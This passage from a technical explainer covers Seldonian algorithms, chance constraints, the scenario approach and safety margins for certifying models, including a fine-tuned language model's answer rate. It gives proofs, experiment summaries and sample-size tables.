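1. The algorithm returns a bad solution only if g(θ_c) > 0 and U(θ_c, D₂) ≤ 0, which means that the bound is wrong. (NSF counts as acceptable by definition.)
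2. The candidate depends on D₁ alone. For any given D₁, θ_c is therefore a fixed solution, while D₂ is still a fresh random sample, because it is independent of D₁. So the bound is wrong with probability at most δ.
3. Since this is true for every possible D₁, it is also true on average over D₁, and Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ.

The second step of the proof fails if the safety data influence the candidate. If the developer also trains on the 1,000 sealed requests, the model may learn to answer those specific requests. It would then answer all 1,000, giving a lower bound of 99.7%, even if it refuses one in five of the harmless requests that users send. The formula is still valid, but the 1,000 requests are no longer a random sample for this model.

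Milder forms of influence can also raise the error probability. The 2015 paper describes a search that tests two policies on all the data and returns whichever passes. Either test can wrongly pass a policy, so the error probability can reach 2δ. A developer who sees NSF, adjusts the model and tests it on the same requests has the same problem.

Test data can also influence the choice of candidate indirectly. In one version of the 2015 algorithm, which ran repeatedly, the result of each safety test determined which policy collected the next batch of data. That batch helped select the next candidate, which was again tested on the old test data. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small and recommended this version because reusing the data gave it much larger test sets. But their theoretical analysis covers only the version that discards its test data after accepting a policy.

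The guarantee holds however the candidate was found, whether by gradient descent, by another company or by a guess. A poor search leads to more NSFs and a weaker objective, but the probability of returning a solution that violates the constraints is still at most δ. This is especially useful for neural networks, because nobody can predict exactly what their training will produce. The proof does assume that the safety data come from the same population as the data the solution will be used on.

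### Approximate bounds and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm is *quasi-Seldonian* if its bound relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that the sample mean is exactly normal. Student's t and bootstrap bounds are the usual examples. The 2015 paper called such algorithms "semi-safe".

Thomas and colleagues compared how much data their algorithm needed with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the stricter guarantee, and with Student's t. In their example of job applicants, ordinary regression favours one group by 0.67. They allowed a gap of 0.1 with δ at 5%, and ran 200 trials for each amount of data. The algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half of the trials with Hoeffding's inequality, and about 10,000 with Student's t. The Hoeffding version never returned a solution that broke the limit, and the t version did so in fewer than 5%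 of trials. In this example, the Hoeffding version needed about thirty times as much data and gave much more protection than the user had asked for.

These results predate the 2026 proof that Gaffke's bound is valid. Using that bound would probably remove most of the thirtyfold difference without giving up the guarantee. For guardrails that average scores in a known range, there is now much less reason to settle for a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

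Where an approximation is unavoidable, Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state the false assumption openly. They also object to calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian "for normally distributed data" if the real data will be only roughly normal.

### When NSF is a safe answer

The framework sets g(NSF) ≤ 0, so returning NSF ("No Solution Found") never violates a constraint. An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy the definition but be useless, so the objective f has to give NSF a low value.

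Whether NSF is safe in practice depends on what happens after the algorithm returns it. It works best where an existing system can stay in place, and Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications that require a new decision. An existing system can also break the limit. Their insulin experiment avoided this problem because it required only that low blood sugar not become more common than under the current settings, so keeping those settings automatically satisfied the constraint.

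The fine-tune must answer at least 90% of harmless requests, an absolute limit that the current model may not meet. If the current model answers 94%, NSF leaves a compliant model in service. If it answers 86%, NSF leaves a model that is further below the limit than many of the candidates the test rejects. A candidate with a true rate of 89.5% would be a clear improvement, yet it would fail the test about 98% of the time. The developer should therefore test the current model too and, if it fails, replace the absolute limit with a relative one until a better model exists.

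An NSF result also doesn't show why the algorithm failed to return a solution. There may be no solution that meets the constraints. UMass notes, for example, that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. A good solution may also exist, but with too little data to prove it, or the search may have produced a poor candidate. The 2019 paper lists explaining an NSF as an open problem. Examining the safety data may help find the reason, but those data can then no longer serve as a fresh test for the next candidate.

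### The 2019 experiments

The 2019 paper used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their average grades over the first three semesters from their scores on nine entrance exams. The guardrail metric was the difference between the average prediction errors for men and for women, with a limit of 0.05 grade points and δ set to 5%. On average, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The table gives the difference in average error for each method.

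| Method | Gap in average error (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Regression with a penalty on the gap, weight 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Regression with a penalty on the gap, weight 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 1 | 0.01 |

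A penalty alone could also close the gap, but only with a suitable weight. The quasi-Seldonian versions stayed within the limit with either weight, though their predictions were slightly less accurate. They never returned NSF in 43,303 runs, but each run left out one student and trained on all the others, so the runs shared nearly all their data. The results show that 43,000 students are enough for this limit, but they are weak evidence of how often the method would fail on new data.

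**Five definitions of fairness.** A second experiment is more informative about failure rates. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under one of five limits on how differently the classifier could treat men and women:

- *Disparate impact*: the rate of positive predictions for one group must be at least 80% of the rate for the other.
- *Demographic parity*: the two rates may differ by at most 0.15.
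- *Equal opportunity*: the false negative rates may differ by at most 0.2.
- *Predictive equality*: the false positive rates may differ by at most 0.2.
- *Equalized odds*: both error rates must be similar, with a tolerance of 0.35.

For each amount of training data, the researchers ran 250 trials. In each trial, they drew a new training set and tested the resulting classifier on a larger set of other students. They compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian classifier with ordinary classifiers and with two methods built for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

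The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under all five definitions, regardless of the amount of data. Ordinary classifiers usually broke it at every amount. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each failed under at least one definition, but part of that comparison puts them at a disadvantage because Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact and Fairlearn had to enforce equalized odds as a stand-in for three of the definitions. The stronger evidence against them is that both often returned unfair classifiers from small training sets, even under definitions they were designed for.

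With little data, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no classifier, and some of the classifiers they did return were less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned classifiers with accuracy close to that of the best alternatives. The paper shows the return rates only as curves. A trial that returns no solution can't violate a limit, so it lowers a method's failure rate when that rate is calculated over all trials. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints always return a classifier, so they are at the greatest disadvantage in this comparison when data are scarce. The comparison is fair for a user with a safe fallback, but less fair for one who needs a classifier regardless.

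**Insulin doses.** The third experiment adjusted a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Its two settings are how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers and how far one unit lowers blood sugar. A hypothetical doctor gives a range for each, and each day the calculator uses a random pair of values from these ranges. The algorithm had to find a narrower range that improved blood sugar overall without making low blood sugar more common, with δ at 5%. The patient was a simulated adult in software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials.

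This algorithm did not split its data. It tested 27 narrower ranges fixed in advance, each covering a quarter of the original range. It computed one bound for each narrower range and one for the current settings, and each of these 28 bounds had a failure probability of 5%/28, or about 0.18%. For each narrower range, it averaged the results from past days on which the random settings fell inside that range, then used a simulation model of a similar patient to reduce the noise in the average. The bounds used Student's t, so the algorithm was quasi-Seldonian.

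In 200 trials, the algorithm sometimes found a new range from one month of data, often did so from about 75 days, and always did from five to six months. It never returned a range that made low blood sugar more common. With no violations in 200 trials, the true violation rate for any given amount of data is below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

A comparison algorithm used the same estimates without the constraint. With little data, it often chose ranges that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized low readings twice as heavily as high ones. From about 75 days, its choices were safe at least 95% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions regularly at about the same point, so the safety test caused little delay in this experiment.

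The researchers repeated the experiment with other constraints and with ten simulated adults, using 32 trials per case, and reported violation rates well below 5%. These repeats cover more cases but don't estimate each rate precisely, since even 32 trials without a violation only show that the rate is below 8.9%. In one repeat, the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials, as intended. The constraint was that high blood sugar must not increase, and each of the 27 ranges would have either broken it or worsened the objective for the original patient.

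### Later extensions

Later work has mostly applied the same test to new kinds of problems. UMass describes a 2019 version for contextual bandits, algorithms that choose one action per case, with experiments on loan repayment, criminal reoffending and an online tutorial. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), by Satija, Thomas and colleagues, returns to improving a policy from recorded data and adds separate safety constraints. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) covers agents that work in teams, where g might penalize collisions or disagreement. Chittepu and colleagues use the data split and the safety test to fine-tune language models.

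*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to accepting or rejecting a new policy outright. The method starts from a policy known to be safe and an untested, optimized policy. It caps how much more likely an action may be under the deployed policy than under the safe one, and uses data from the safe policy to set the cap. Raising the cap moves behaviour from the safe policy towards the optimized one, so weak evidence leads to a smaller change instead of NSF.

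This guarantee, however, keeps the *expected* loss at or below a limit, averaged over both the data used to set the cap and later cases. Suppose the limit on refusals is 10%, and half of all possible data sets lead to a policy that refuses 4% of requests while the other half lead to one that refuses 16%. The average is exactly 10%, so the guarantee holds. A Seldonian algorithm with δ at 5% could not behave this way, because at most 5% of its runs may return a policy that breaks the limit.

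### What δ does not mean

δ limits the share of all runs that return a bad solution, including runs that end in "No Solution Found" (NSF). Among only the runs that return a solution, the share of bad ones can be far higher than δ.

Suppose 100 candidate models are each tested on their own fresh sample of 1,000 requests. Ninety have true answer rates marginally below 90%, and each of these passes about 5% of the time, for an average of 4.5 false passes. The other ten have a true rate of 91% and pass 27% of the time, for an average of 2.7 correct passes. About 62% of the models that pass are therefore bad. The guarantee still holds, because only 4.5 of the 100 runs return a bad model on average.

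In general, if a share b of the candidates break the limit and pass with probability q, while the rest pass with probability w, then

share of passes that are bad = b·q / (b·q + (1 − b)·w).

The guarantee controls only q. The table shows how much the other quantities matter.

| 100 candidates | Requests per test | Bad passes | Good passes | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 just below 90%, 10 at 91% | 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 62% |
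| 50 just below 90%, 50 at 91% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 16% |
| 90 just below 90%, 10 at 91% | 10,000 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 32% |
| 90 at 88%, 10 at 91% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.7 | under 1% |

A larger safety test helps mainly by accepting more of the good models. Better candidates help more, and their quality depends on the search. To work out what share of accepted models are bad, a developer therefore needs an estimate of how often the search produces good ones, which the safety test does not provide.

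δ also applies to only a single run. If a developer runs the algorithm k times, the chance of at least one bad return can be as high as kδ. The 2015 paper gave this limit as 2δ for any number of runs, and Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

The bad models that pass usually fall just short of the threshold. With 1,000 requests, a model with an 89.9% answer rate passes about 4% of the time, while a model at 88% passes less than once in 5,000 tests. An answer rate of 89.9% is hardly worse than 90%, so a high share of bad models among the accepted ones may do little harm. This share matters more if the threshold is a legal limit, or if each accepted model becomes the baseline for the next.

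## Chance constraints: limiting how often an outcome breaks the limit

A Seldonian algorithm limits how often unlucky data lead to a bad solution. Even a sound solution can sometimes have a bad outcome, and many planning problems also need a limit on how often that happens. An electricity grid with just enough supply for the average hour falls short in about half of all hours, while enough supply for every conceivable hour would cost too much. A *chance constraint* is a compromise that allows the outcome to break its limit, but only with a small stated probability.

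Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first problem of this kind to 1958. A year later, Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented the approach as a way to plan over time under uncertainty. The usual form today is

minimize the cost of x, subject to Pr(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is the decision, ξ is the random quantity observed afterwards, and f is the amount by which the outcome exceeds its limit. Suppose a grid operator buys x megawatts (MW) of supply, and demand in a random hour is ξ. Then f = ξ − x, and if ε is 5%, supply may fall short of demand in at most 5% of hours.

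### The difference between ε and δ

ε describes the outcomes of a decision that the operator has already made. δ describes the data that led to the decision. If the operator chooses x from the records of a few hundred hours, and those hours happened to be mild, x will be too low. A method with ε at 5% and δ at one in a million returns a decision that falls short in more than 5% of hours for at most one in a million of the possible samples. (Many papers write β for this second probability.)

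How often shortfalls happen depends on ε, so a tiny δ does not make them rare. For the sampling methods below, making δ tiny takes little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, while it grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

### Limits on averages and limits on frequency

Unlike a limit on an average, which allows good outcomes to offset bad ones, a chance constraint limits how often violations occur, regardless of their size. Suppose a chatbot should respond within two seconds. If it takes one second for 60% of requests and three seconds for the rest, its average of 1.8 seconds is within the limit, but 40% of its responses are late. If it takes one second for 95% of requests and a minute for the rest, it meets a chance constraint that allows 5% of responses to be late (ε = 0.05), but its average is almost four seconds.

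A chance constraint is also a limit on an average. Let V be 1 when the outcome breaks its limit and 0 otherwise. The mean of V is the probability of a violation, so the constraint requires this mean to be at most ε. To certify a finished decision, the operator can count the violations in a held-out set and compute an upper Clopper–Pearson bound on their rate.

The 90% answer rate in the safety fine-tune is a chance constraint in which a refusal counts as a violation and ε is 10%. With a graded metric such as harmfulness, the developer can limit the average, as Chittepu and colleagues did, or use a chance constraint to limit the share of responses that exceed a set level.

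### Several limits at once

Each power line in a grid can overload. *Individual* chance constraints limit the probability of an overload on each line separately. A *joint* chance constraint limits the probability that at least one line overloads. With ten lines and a 5% limit on each, at least one line could be overloaded in up to 50% of hours, or about 40% if the overloads are independent.

Geng and Xie describe two ways to reduce a joint constraint to individual ones. The operator can divide ε among the lines, giving each of the ten 0.5%. This is always safe, but it is stricter than necessary when the same hot afternoon overloads several lines. The operator can also replace the ten values of f with their maximum, which is above zero whenever any line overloads. This is exact, but the maximum is often harder to optimize than the original functions. A held-out test avoids both problems because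 it only counts the hours with at least one overload.

### Why the search is difficult

The probability of a violation rarely has a usable formula, so checking even a single decision usually means simulating many outcomes. The set of acceptable decisions may also not be convex, which means that a straight line between two acceptable decisions can pass through unacceptable ones. Suppose there are 20 equally likely scenarios and ε is 5%, so a decision may break the limit in any one of them. The acceptable decisions then form 20 overlapping regions, one for each scenario in which the limit may be broken. Each region may be convex, but their union generally is not. A search that improves x in small steps can get stuck in one region while the best decision lies in another.

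### Safe approximation: a fixed number of standard deviations

One way around both difficulties is to replace the chance constraint with a stricter constraint that is easier to handle. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, looked for versions of the problem with no random elements left. A common one is

mean + κ × standard deviation ≤ limit,

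where the mean and standard deviation belong to the uncertain quantity. If demand is normally distributed and ε is 5%, κ is 1.645 and the new constraint is exactly equivalent to the old one. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006) extended such exact conversions to a wider class, the radial distributions.

If the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a κ that works for every distribution:

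κ = √((1 − ε)/ε) = √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36.

The large value is necessary. Suppose demand has a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW. It could be about 989 MW in nearly 95% of hours and just under 1,218 MW in the others. In that case, only a supply close to 1,218 MW would be enough.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, studied a further option that accounts for the size of violations. This option requires the average of f over the worst 5% of outcomes (the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR) to be at most zero. If it is, no more than 5% of outcomes can exceed the limit. They showed that CVaR is the least conservative approximation in a broad family of convex ones.

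| Safe approximation | κ at ε = 5% | Supply needed | κ at ε = 0.1% | Supply needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 1.645 | 1,082 MW | 3.09 | 1,155 MW |
| CVaR, normal demand | 2.06 | 1,103 MW | 3.37 | 1,168 MW |
| Any distribution (Cantelli) | 4.36 | 1,218 MW | 31.6 | 2,580 MW |

When violations must be rare, the assumed distribution affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation. Few operators would buy 2,580 MW to meet an average demand of 1,000 MW, so in practice they have to assume something about the distribution's tail or sample it.

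The standard deviation may also depend on the decision. An operator who spreads purchases over several independent wind farms has a less variable supply and needs a smaller reserve, and the optimizer can take advantage of this. With normal distributions and ε at or below one half, the problem stays convex, so a computer can solve it quickly.

These values of κ do not depend on δ, because they assume that the mean and standard deviation are known. If the operator estimates both from data and uses 1.645, the supply is too low in about half of all samples, the same failure rate as a point-estimate check at the threshold. Reducing that rate to a δ of 5% with 100 hours of normally distributed demand requires a κ of 1.93. Geng and Xie warn that CVaR computed from samples is also not necessarily safe, and that nobody knows exactly how many samples would make it safe.

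### Sample average approximation: a stricter limit on the sample

*Sample average approximation* (SAA) draws N scenarios directly from the data, such as N recorded hours, and looks for the decision with the best objective value that violates the constraint in at most a share α of them. If α is set equal to ε, here 5%, the optimizer selects a decision that violates the constraint in the 5% of scenarios where satisfying it would worsen the objective most, and goes right up to the limit in the others. The true violation rate is therefore often above 5%.

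Luedtke and Ahmed's *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (2007) corrects for this by setting α below ε. Their method can also add a margin γ, so a scenario counts as satisfied only if f(x, ξ) + γ ≤ 0.

The margin makes it possible to cover infinitely many decisions with a finite calculation. Suppose f changes by at most L for each unit of change in x, and each of the n variables ranges over a width of at most D. The proof places a grid over the unacceptable decisions, fine enough that f differs by at most γ between any such decision and the nearest grid point. If an unacceptable decision passes a scenario with margin γ, the grid point next to it passes without the margin. It is therefore enough to show that no grid point is likely to pass. Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022), in *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary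 Environments*, tightened the resulting bound to

Pr(some unacceptable decision passes) ≤ (LD/γ + 1)ⁿ × Pr(at most αN violations in N scenarios),

where the last probability is binomial with a violation rate of ε.

With ten variables, ε at 5%, α at 2.5%, δ at one in a million, and a margin of 1% of LD, the bound requires about 7,100 scenarios, plus about 580 for each additional variable. If α is zero, 1,170 scenarios are enough, but the decision has to satisfy the constraint in all of them.

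Finding the best decision is hard because the solver must also choose which scenarios may break the limit. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 scenarios out of 1,000. Integer-programming solvers avoid checking every combination, but their running time still grows quickly with the number of scenarios, N.

Gradient methods also have trouble with this constraint because, when nearly every scenario passes, a small change in x hardly affects the violation rate, so the gradient barely indicates how close the limit is. *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter, 2019) therefore constrains the 95th percentile of f, which is at most zero exactly when at least 95% of outcomes respect the limit. In a one-variable example, a standard solver needed six iterations with the percentile constraint, whatever range of x it searched.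 With the probability constraint, it needed up to 36 iterations, and it wrongly reported that no solution existed when the range was unlimited.

SAA can also estimate how much worse a cautious method's decision is than the true optimum. If α is *larger* than ε, the true optimal decision will almost certainly pass on the sample. If it does, the lowest objective value among all passing decisions is no higher than the true optimum. With α at 7% and ε at 5%, 3,745 scenarios give this lower bound with 95% confidence. The operator can compare it with the objective value of the chosen decision.

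### The scenario approach: satisfy every sampled constraint

In the *scenario approach*, the operator draws N scenarios and picks the decision with the best objective value among those that satisfy the constraint in every sampled scenario. If f is convex in x, this is an ordinary convex problem, because the operator doesn't have to choose which scenarios may violate the constraint. The operator doesn't need to know the distribution.

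The operator only has to choose N. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, gave a simple sufficient number:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n).

For ten variables, ε at 5% and δ at one in a million, this is 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios. An exact formula, which Geng and Xie also give, lowers the figure to 643. It requires that

Pr(at most n − 1 violations in N trials, at a violation rate of ε) ≤ δ.

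This is the calculation behind the Clopper–Pearson bound. The 643 scenarios used to choose the decision give the same bound as a fresh test of 643 scenarios with nine failures, even though the decision broke the limit in none of them. With a single variable, the equivalent number of failures drops to zero, and the formula becomes the zero-failure rule from the section on confidence bounds. The required number of scenarios grows slowly as the confidence rises. At δ = 5%, the exact number is 311, so making δ 50,000 times smaller only roughly doubles it.

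The penalty depends on the number of *support scenarios*, those whose removal would change the solution. In a convex problem with two variables, the best decision typically lies at a corner where two constraints meet, and removing any other constraint does not change it. With n variables, there are at most n support scenarios.

Drawing N + 1 scenarios and setting one aside at random shows why this number limits the risk. The solution to the other N can violate the one set aside only if that one is a support scenario of the full set. At most n of the N + 1 are support scenarios, so the average probability of a violation is at most n/(N + 1). The exact formula comes from extending this argument from the average to the whole distribution of that probability.

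With 643 scenarios and ten variables, the average violation rate is at most 1.6%, well below the permitted 5%, so the solution loses performance by being stricter than required. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation, since it can be highly conservative and gives no direct control over the violation rate.

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, recover some of the loss by letting the optimizer drop k scenarios after seeing them. Choosing which scenarios to drop also weakens the guarantee. With 2,000 scenarios and the same ε, δ and ten variables, their bound allows the optimizer to drop 25, while a solution tested on 2,000 fresh scenarios could fail 56 and still pass.

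### Guarantees before and after solving

The sample sizes so far come from guarantees made *before solving*. The operator can calculate these sizes without seeing any data, and the resulting decision will be acceptable with probability 1 − δ. Such a guarantee has to cover every decision the optimizer might choose. The scenario approach achieves this through convexity, and SAA by counting grid points, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

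*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach*, a 2019 paper on scheduling power plants, notes that the scenario proofs use convexity only to cap the number of support scenarios. Without convexity, there is generally no cap. According to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), the corresponding number can be as large as N, in which case the data give no guarantee about new scenarios. A neural network that memorizes its training examples is close to this case, because removing any example changes the weights. Even if training were convex, the simple formula would require 120 billion requests for a model with three billion weights.

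Two results that rely on extra structure in the problem are exceptions. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) derives bounds that do not depend explicitly on the number of variables, and *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) gives guarantees for a large class of non-convex problems before they are solved.

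A guarantee *after solving* only has to cover the decision that the optimizer returned. One kind reuses the design data. In a rule for convex problems that Geng and Xie call "wait and judge", the operator solves the problem first and then counts the support scenarios. If only three of the 643 scenarios are support scenarios, the certified violation rate falls from 5% to 3.8%. If all ten possible support scenarios are present, it rises to 5.9%, so waiting can also loosen the guarantee. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended this approach to non-convex problems. The approach saves data because the same scenarios serve for design and certification, as Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) stress in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*. But in a non-convex problem, finding the smallest set of scenarios that determines the solution can itself be very hard.

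The other kind is the binomial test on fresh scenarios. It works however the decision was chosen, because the test scenarios weren't used to choose it, and it doesn't require convexity or a count of variables. The Seldonian guarantee holds for any search method for the same reason.

| Method (ε = 5%, δ = one in a million, 10 variables) | Scenarios | Needs convexity | Grows with the number of variables |
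|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, α = 2.5%, margin 1% of LD | about 7,100 | No | Yes |
| SAA, α = 0, margin 1% of LD | 1,170 | No | Yes |
| Scenario approach, simple formula | 953 | Yes | Yes |
| Scenario approach, exact formula | 643 | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh test with no failures | 270 | No | No |

The 270 scenarios in the last row are in addition to the data used for the design, and the decision may fail the test. A decision that violates the constraint 1.6% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting through 270 fresh scenarios without a failure. A realistic test has to be larger and allow some failures, like the 56 in 2,000 above. This approach lets the operator use any model and any optimizer, but it doesn't guarantee a solution.

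### Designing on few scenarios and testing on many

Counting violations usually takes much less computation than optimizing, so it can make sense to design on a few scenarios, test on many, and repeat until a decision passes. Calafiore (2017), in *Repetitive Scenario Design*, worked out how many rounds this takes. A smaller design sample reduces the computation in each round but makes the resulting decision less likely to pass.

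Cannon (2017), in *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, uses the same two stages to bring the violation rate close to ε from either side. One example looks for the smallest four-dimensional ball that contains about 80% of a normal distribution. The share left outside has to be between 19% and 21%, with a probability of at least 90%. The method goes as follows:

1. Draw 15 points and find the smallest ball that contains all of them.
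2. Count how many of 100,000 sampled points lie outside the ball.
3. Repeat both steps 84 times with new points, and keep the ball whose count is closest to the target.

Fifteen points are deliberately far too few for a guarantee before solving. A ball around thousands of points would leave almost nothing outside, while balls around 15 points vary widely, and a few of the 84 leave out close to 20%. Those few can then be identified from the count.

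Keeping the best of 84 tested solutions normally requires a stricter δ. Cannon's bound needs no such correction because scenario theory already gives the distribution of the solutions' violation rates before they are tested. This argument relies on convexity, so a developer who picks the best of 84 neural networks can't use it.

Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, drop the convexity requirement and pay for the selection explicitly. Their method, ACCESS, is for problems with yes-or-no decisions, such as which items to pack under uncertain weights. It solves many small problems, each with a single scenario and with capacities reduced by an adjustable amount, a form of safety margin. A search on 10,000 scenarios tunes the reduction. This produces 1,000 candidates, which ACCESS then tests on a million fresh scenarios. The certified version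 accepts a candidate only if its measured success rate exceeds the required rate by

√(ln(1,000/0.05) / (2 × 1,000,000)) = 0.22 percentage points.

This is Hoeffding's margin with a δ of 5% divided among the 1,000 candidates. SAA's margin has to hold for every decision its optimizer could choose, and a problem with 100 yes-or-no variables can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

In experiments on packing, matching and routing problems, the certified version met the required rate in every instance. In each setting, its objective value was on average at most 0.64% worse than that of the best acceptable solution from any method. Two safe approximations were between 0.9% and 10.4% worse. SAA with 1,000 scenarios often broke the constraint, and at a required rate of 99% it did so in every instance of the two larger packing problems. Frequent failures were likely, though, because the SAA runs applied the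 required rate itself to the sample instead of the stricter α that Luedtke and Ahmed's guarantee depends on. The comparison with the safe approximations is more informative because those methods were used as intended.

The certified version could probably improve further with a binomial bound. Its largest losses came at the 99% level, where Hoeffding's inequality is especially loose and a binomial bound would need a margin of only about 0.04 points.

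The million test scenarios came from a simulator, which could produce as many as the researchers wanted. A developer with 1,000 real requests and 1,000 candidate models would need a Hoeffding margin of seven percentage points, so a model would have to answer 97% of the requests before the developer could certify a rate of 90%.

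## Safety margins: aiming inside the limit during the search

A search that aims for exactly the limit usually produces a model that fails the safety test. In the running example, a model with a true rate of exactly 90% meets the limit but reaches the required 916 answers out of 1,000 only about 5% of the time. The search therefore has to aim higher, with a safety margin between its target and the limit. If the search hits its target, the binomial distribution gives the model's chance of passing the test.

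| True answer rate the search achieves | Chance of passing the safety test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 91% | 27% |
| 91.6% | 53% |
| 92% | 70% |
| 93% | 96% |

A model with a true rate of 91.6%, the measured rate that the test requires, has only about an even chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a true rate of about 92.9%, nearly three points above the limit. That margin reduces performance on the objective, so the developer wants the smallest margin that is enough to pass.

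### Test noise and overfitting

The table assumes the model's true rate is known during the search. In practice, the rate can only be estimated from the search data, so the margin has to cover overfitting to that data as well as noise in the upcoming test.

The margin needed for test noise depends on the number of test requests, the spread of the results and δ. The developer knows the number of requests and δ in advance and can estimate the spread, so they can calculate this part of the margin with a formula before the test.

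Overfitting makes a model look better on the search data than it is. Suppose the developer compares 20 versions on the 250 requests set aside for the search, and all 20 have a true rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best version will measure about 93% on average. That version looks safe enough to pass, but it will fail the test 95% of the time because its true rate is still 90%. The gap between the measured and true rates grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the amount of search data. For a neural network trained directly on those requests, the gap usually has no formula. The developer can estimate it by keeping part of the search data out of training, or add a rough allowance for it.

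### Fixed margins and computed margins

The simplest margin is a fixed number of percentage points. For example, a developer might accept any model that scores at least 92% when the limit is 90%. The protection this gives depends on the size of the test. The table compares this margin with the Clopper–Pearson bound at a δ of 5%.

| Test requests | Fixed rule: model at 90% passes | Fixed rule: model at 91% passes | Measured rate the bound requires | Bound: model at 90% passes | Bound: model at 91% passes |
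|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 45% | 96% | 2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 15% | 91.6% | 5% | 27% |
| 10,000 | practically never | practically never | 90.5% | 5% | 96% |

With 100 requests, the fixed rule passes a model at exactly 90% about a third of the time, and a model slightly below 90% nearly as often. With 10,000 requests, it rejects practically every model at 91%, although the data are sufficient to certify nearly all of them. The two-point margin matches the bound only for tests of about 650 requests.

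A fixed margin also doesn't adjust for how much the results vary. Graded scores with a small spread need a much smaller margin than yes/no results.

A larger margin than necessary can reduce performance. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) compared a fixed maximum margin for an automatic controller with margins that shrink once the data certify a smaller value. In one setting, the best version used a margin 48% smaller on average and cut the mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. It had no failures in 200 runs, which puts the failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Another version with a different certification method reduced the average margin by only 3%, so a computed margin saves little if the bound used to compute it is loose.

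Tightening a constraint also changes the solution, so a margin measured on one solution may not suit the next. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem for controllers whose margins come from earlier data. It calculates that one test of the original margin on 200 fresh episodes would have certified six of 20 locomotion controllers. Testing a sequence of margins, each on new episodes, certified all 20. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because a model retrained with a different margin may overfit by a different amount.

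### Predicting the safety test during the search

Seldonian algorithms compute the margin by predicting the result of the safety test for every solution the search considers. The simple algorithm from UMass chooses the candidate with the best objective value among those that satisfy

mean of g on D₁ + 2 × t × (standard deviation of g on D₁) / √n₂ ≤ 0.

Here D₁ is the search data, n₂ is the number of cases in the safety data D₂, and t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution. The algorithm can use n₂ without using the results from D₂, so it can estimate how wide the interval will be in the final test. That test uses the same formula, but with the results from D₂ and without the factor of 2.

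The UMass tutorial first presents the search without doubling the width of the confidence interval. This can work well when the objective and the constraint favour the same solutions. When they conflict, the search tends to be overconfident, probably because it overfits D₁. The tutorial therefore doubles the width, which it calls a "hack".

In the running example, the search targets a measured rate of about 91.5% with the single width and 92.7% with the doubled width. The next table shows how often the resulting model passes the safety test when its true rate equals the target and when overfitting leaves it below the target.

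| Width in the search | Target | No overfitting | True rate 1 point lower | True rate 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 91.5% | 48% | 13% | 2% |
| Double | 92.7% | 92% | 57% | 18% |
| Triple | 93.8% | over 99% | 93% | 62% |

Doubling is about right for test noise alone, since one width covers the reserve the test requires and the other covers an unlucky test sample. It leaves little room for overfitting. The formula also divides by √n₂, so the margin doesn't grow when there is little search data. With the usual split of 20% for the search and 80% for the test, the search estimate has twice the standard error of the test estimate, even before overfitting. A developer with little search data or a very flexible model may therefore need a factor above 2.

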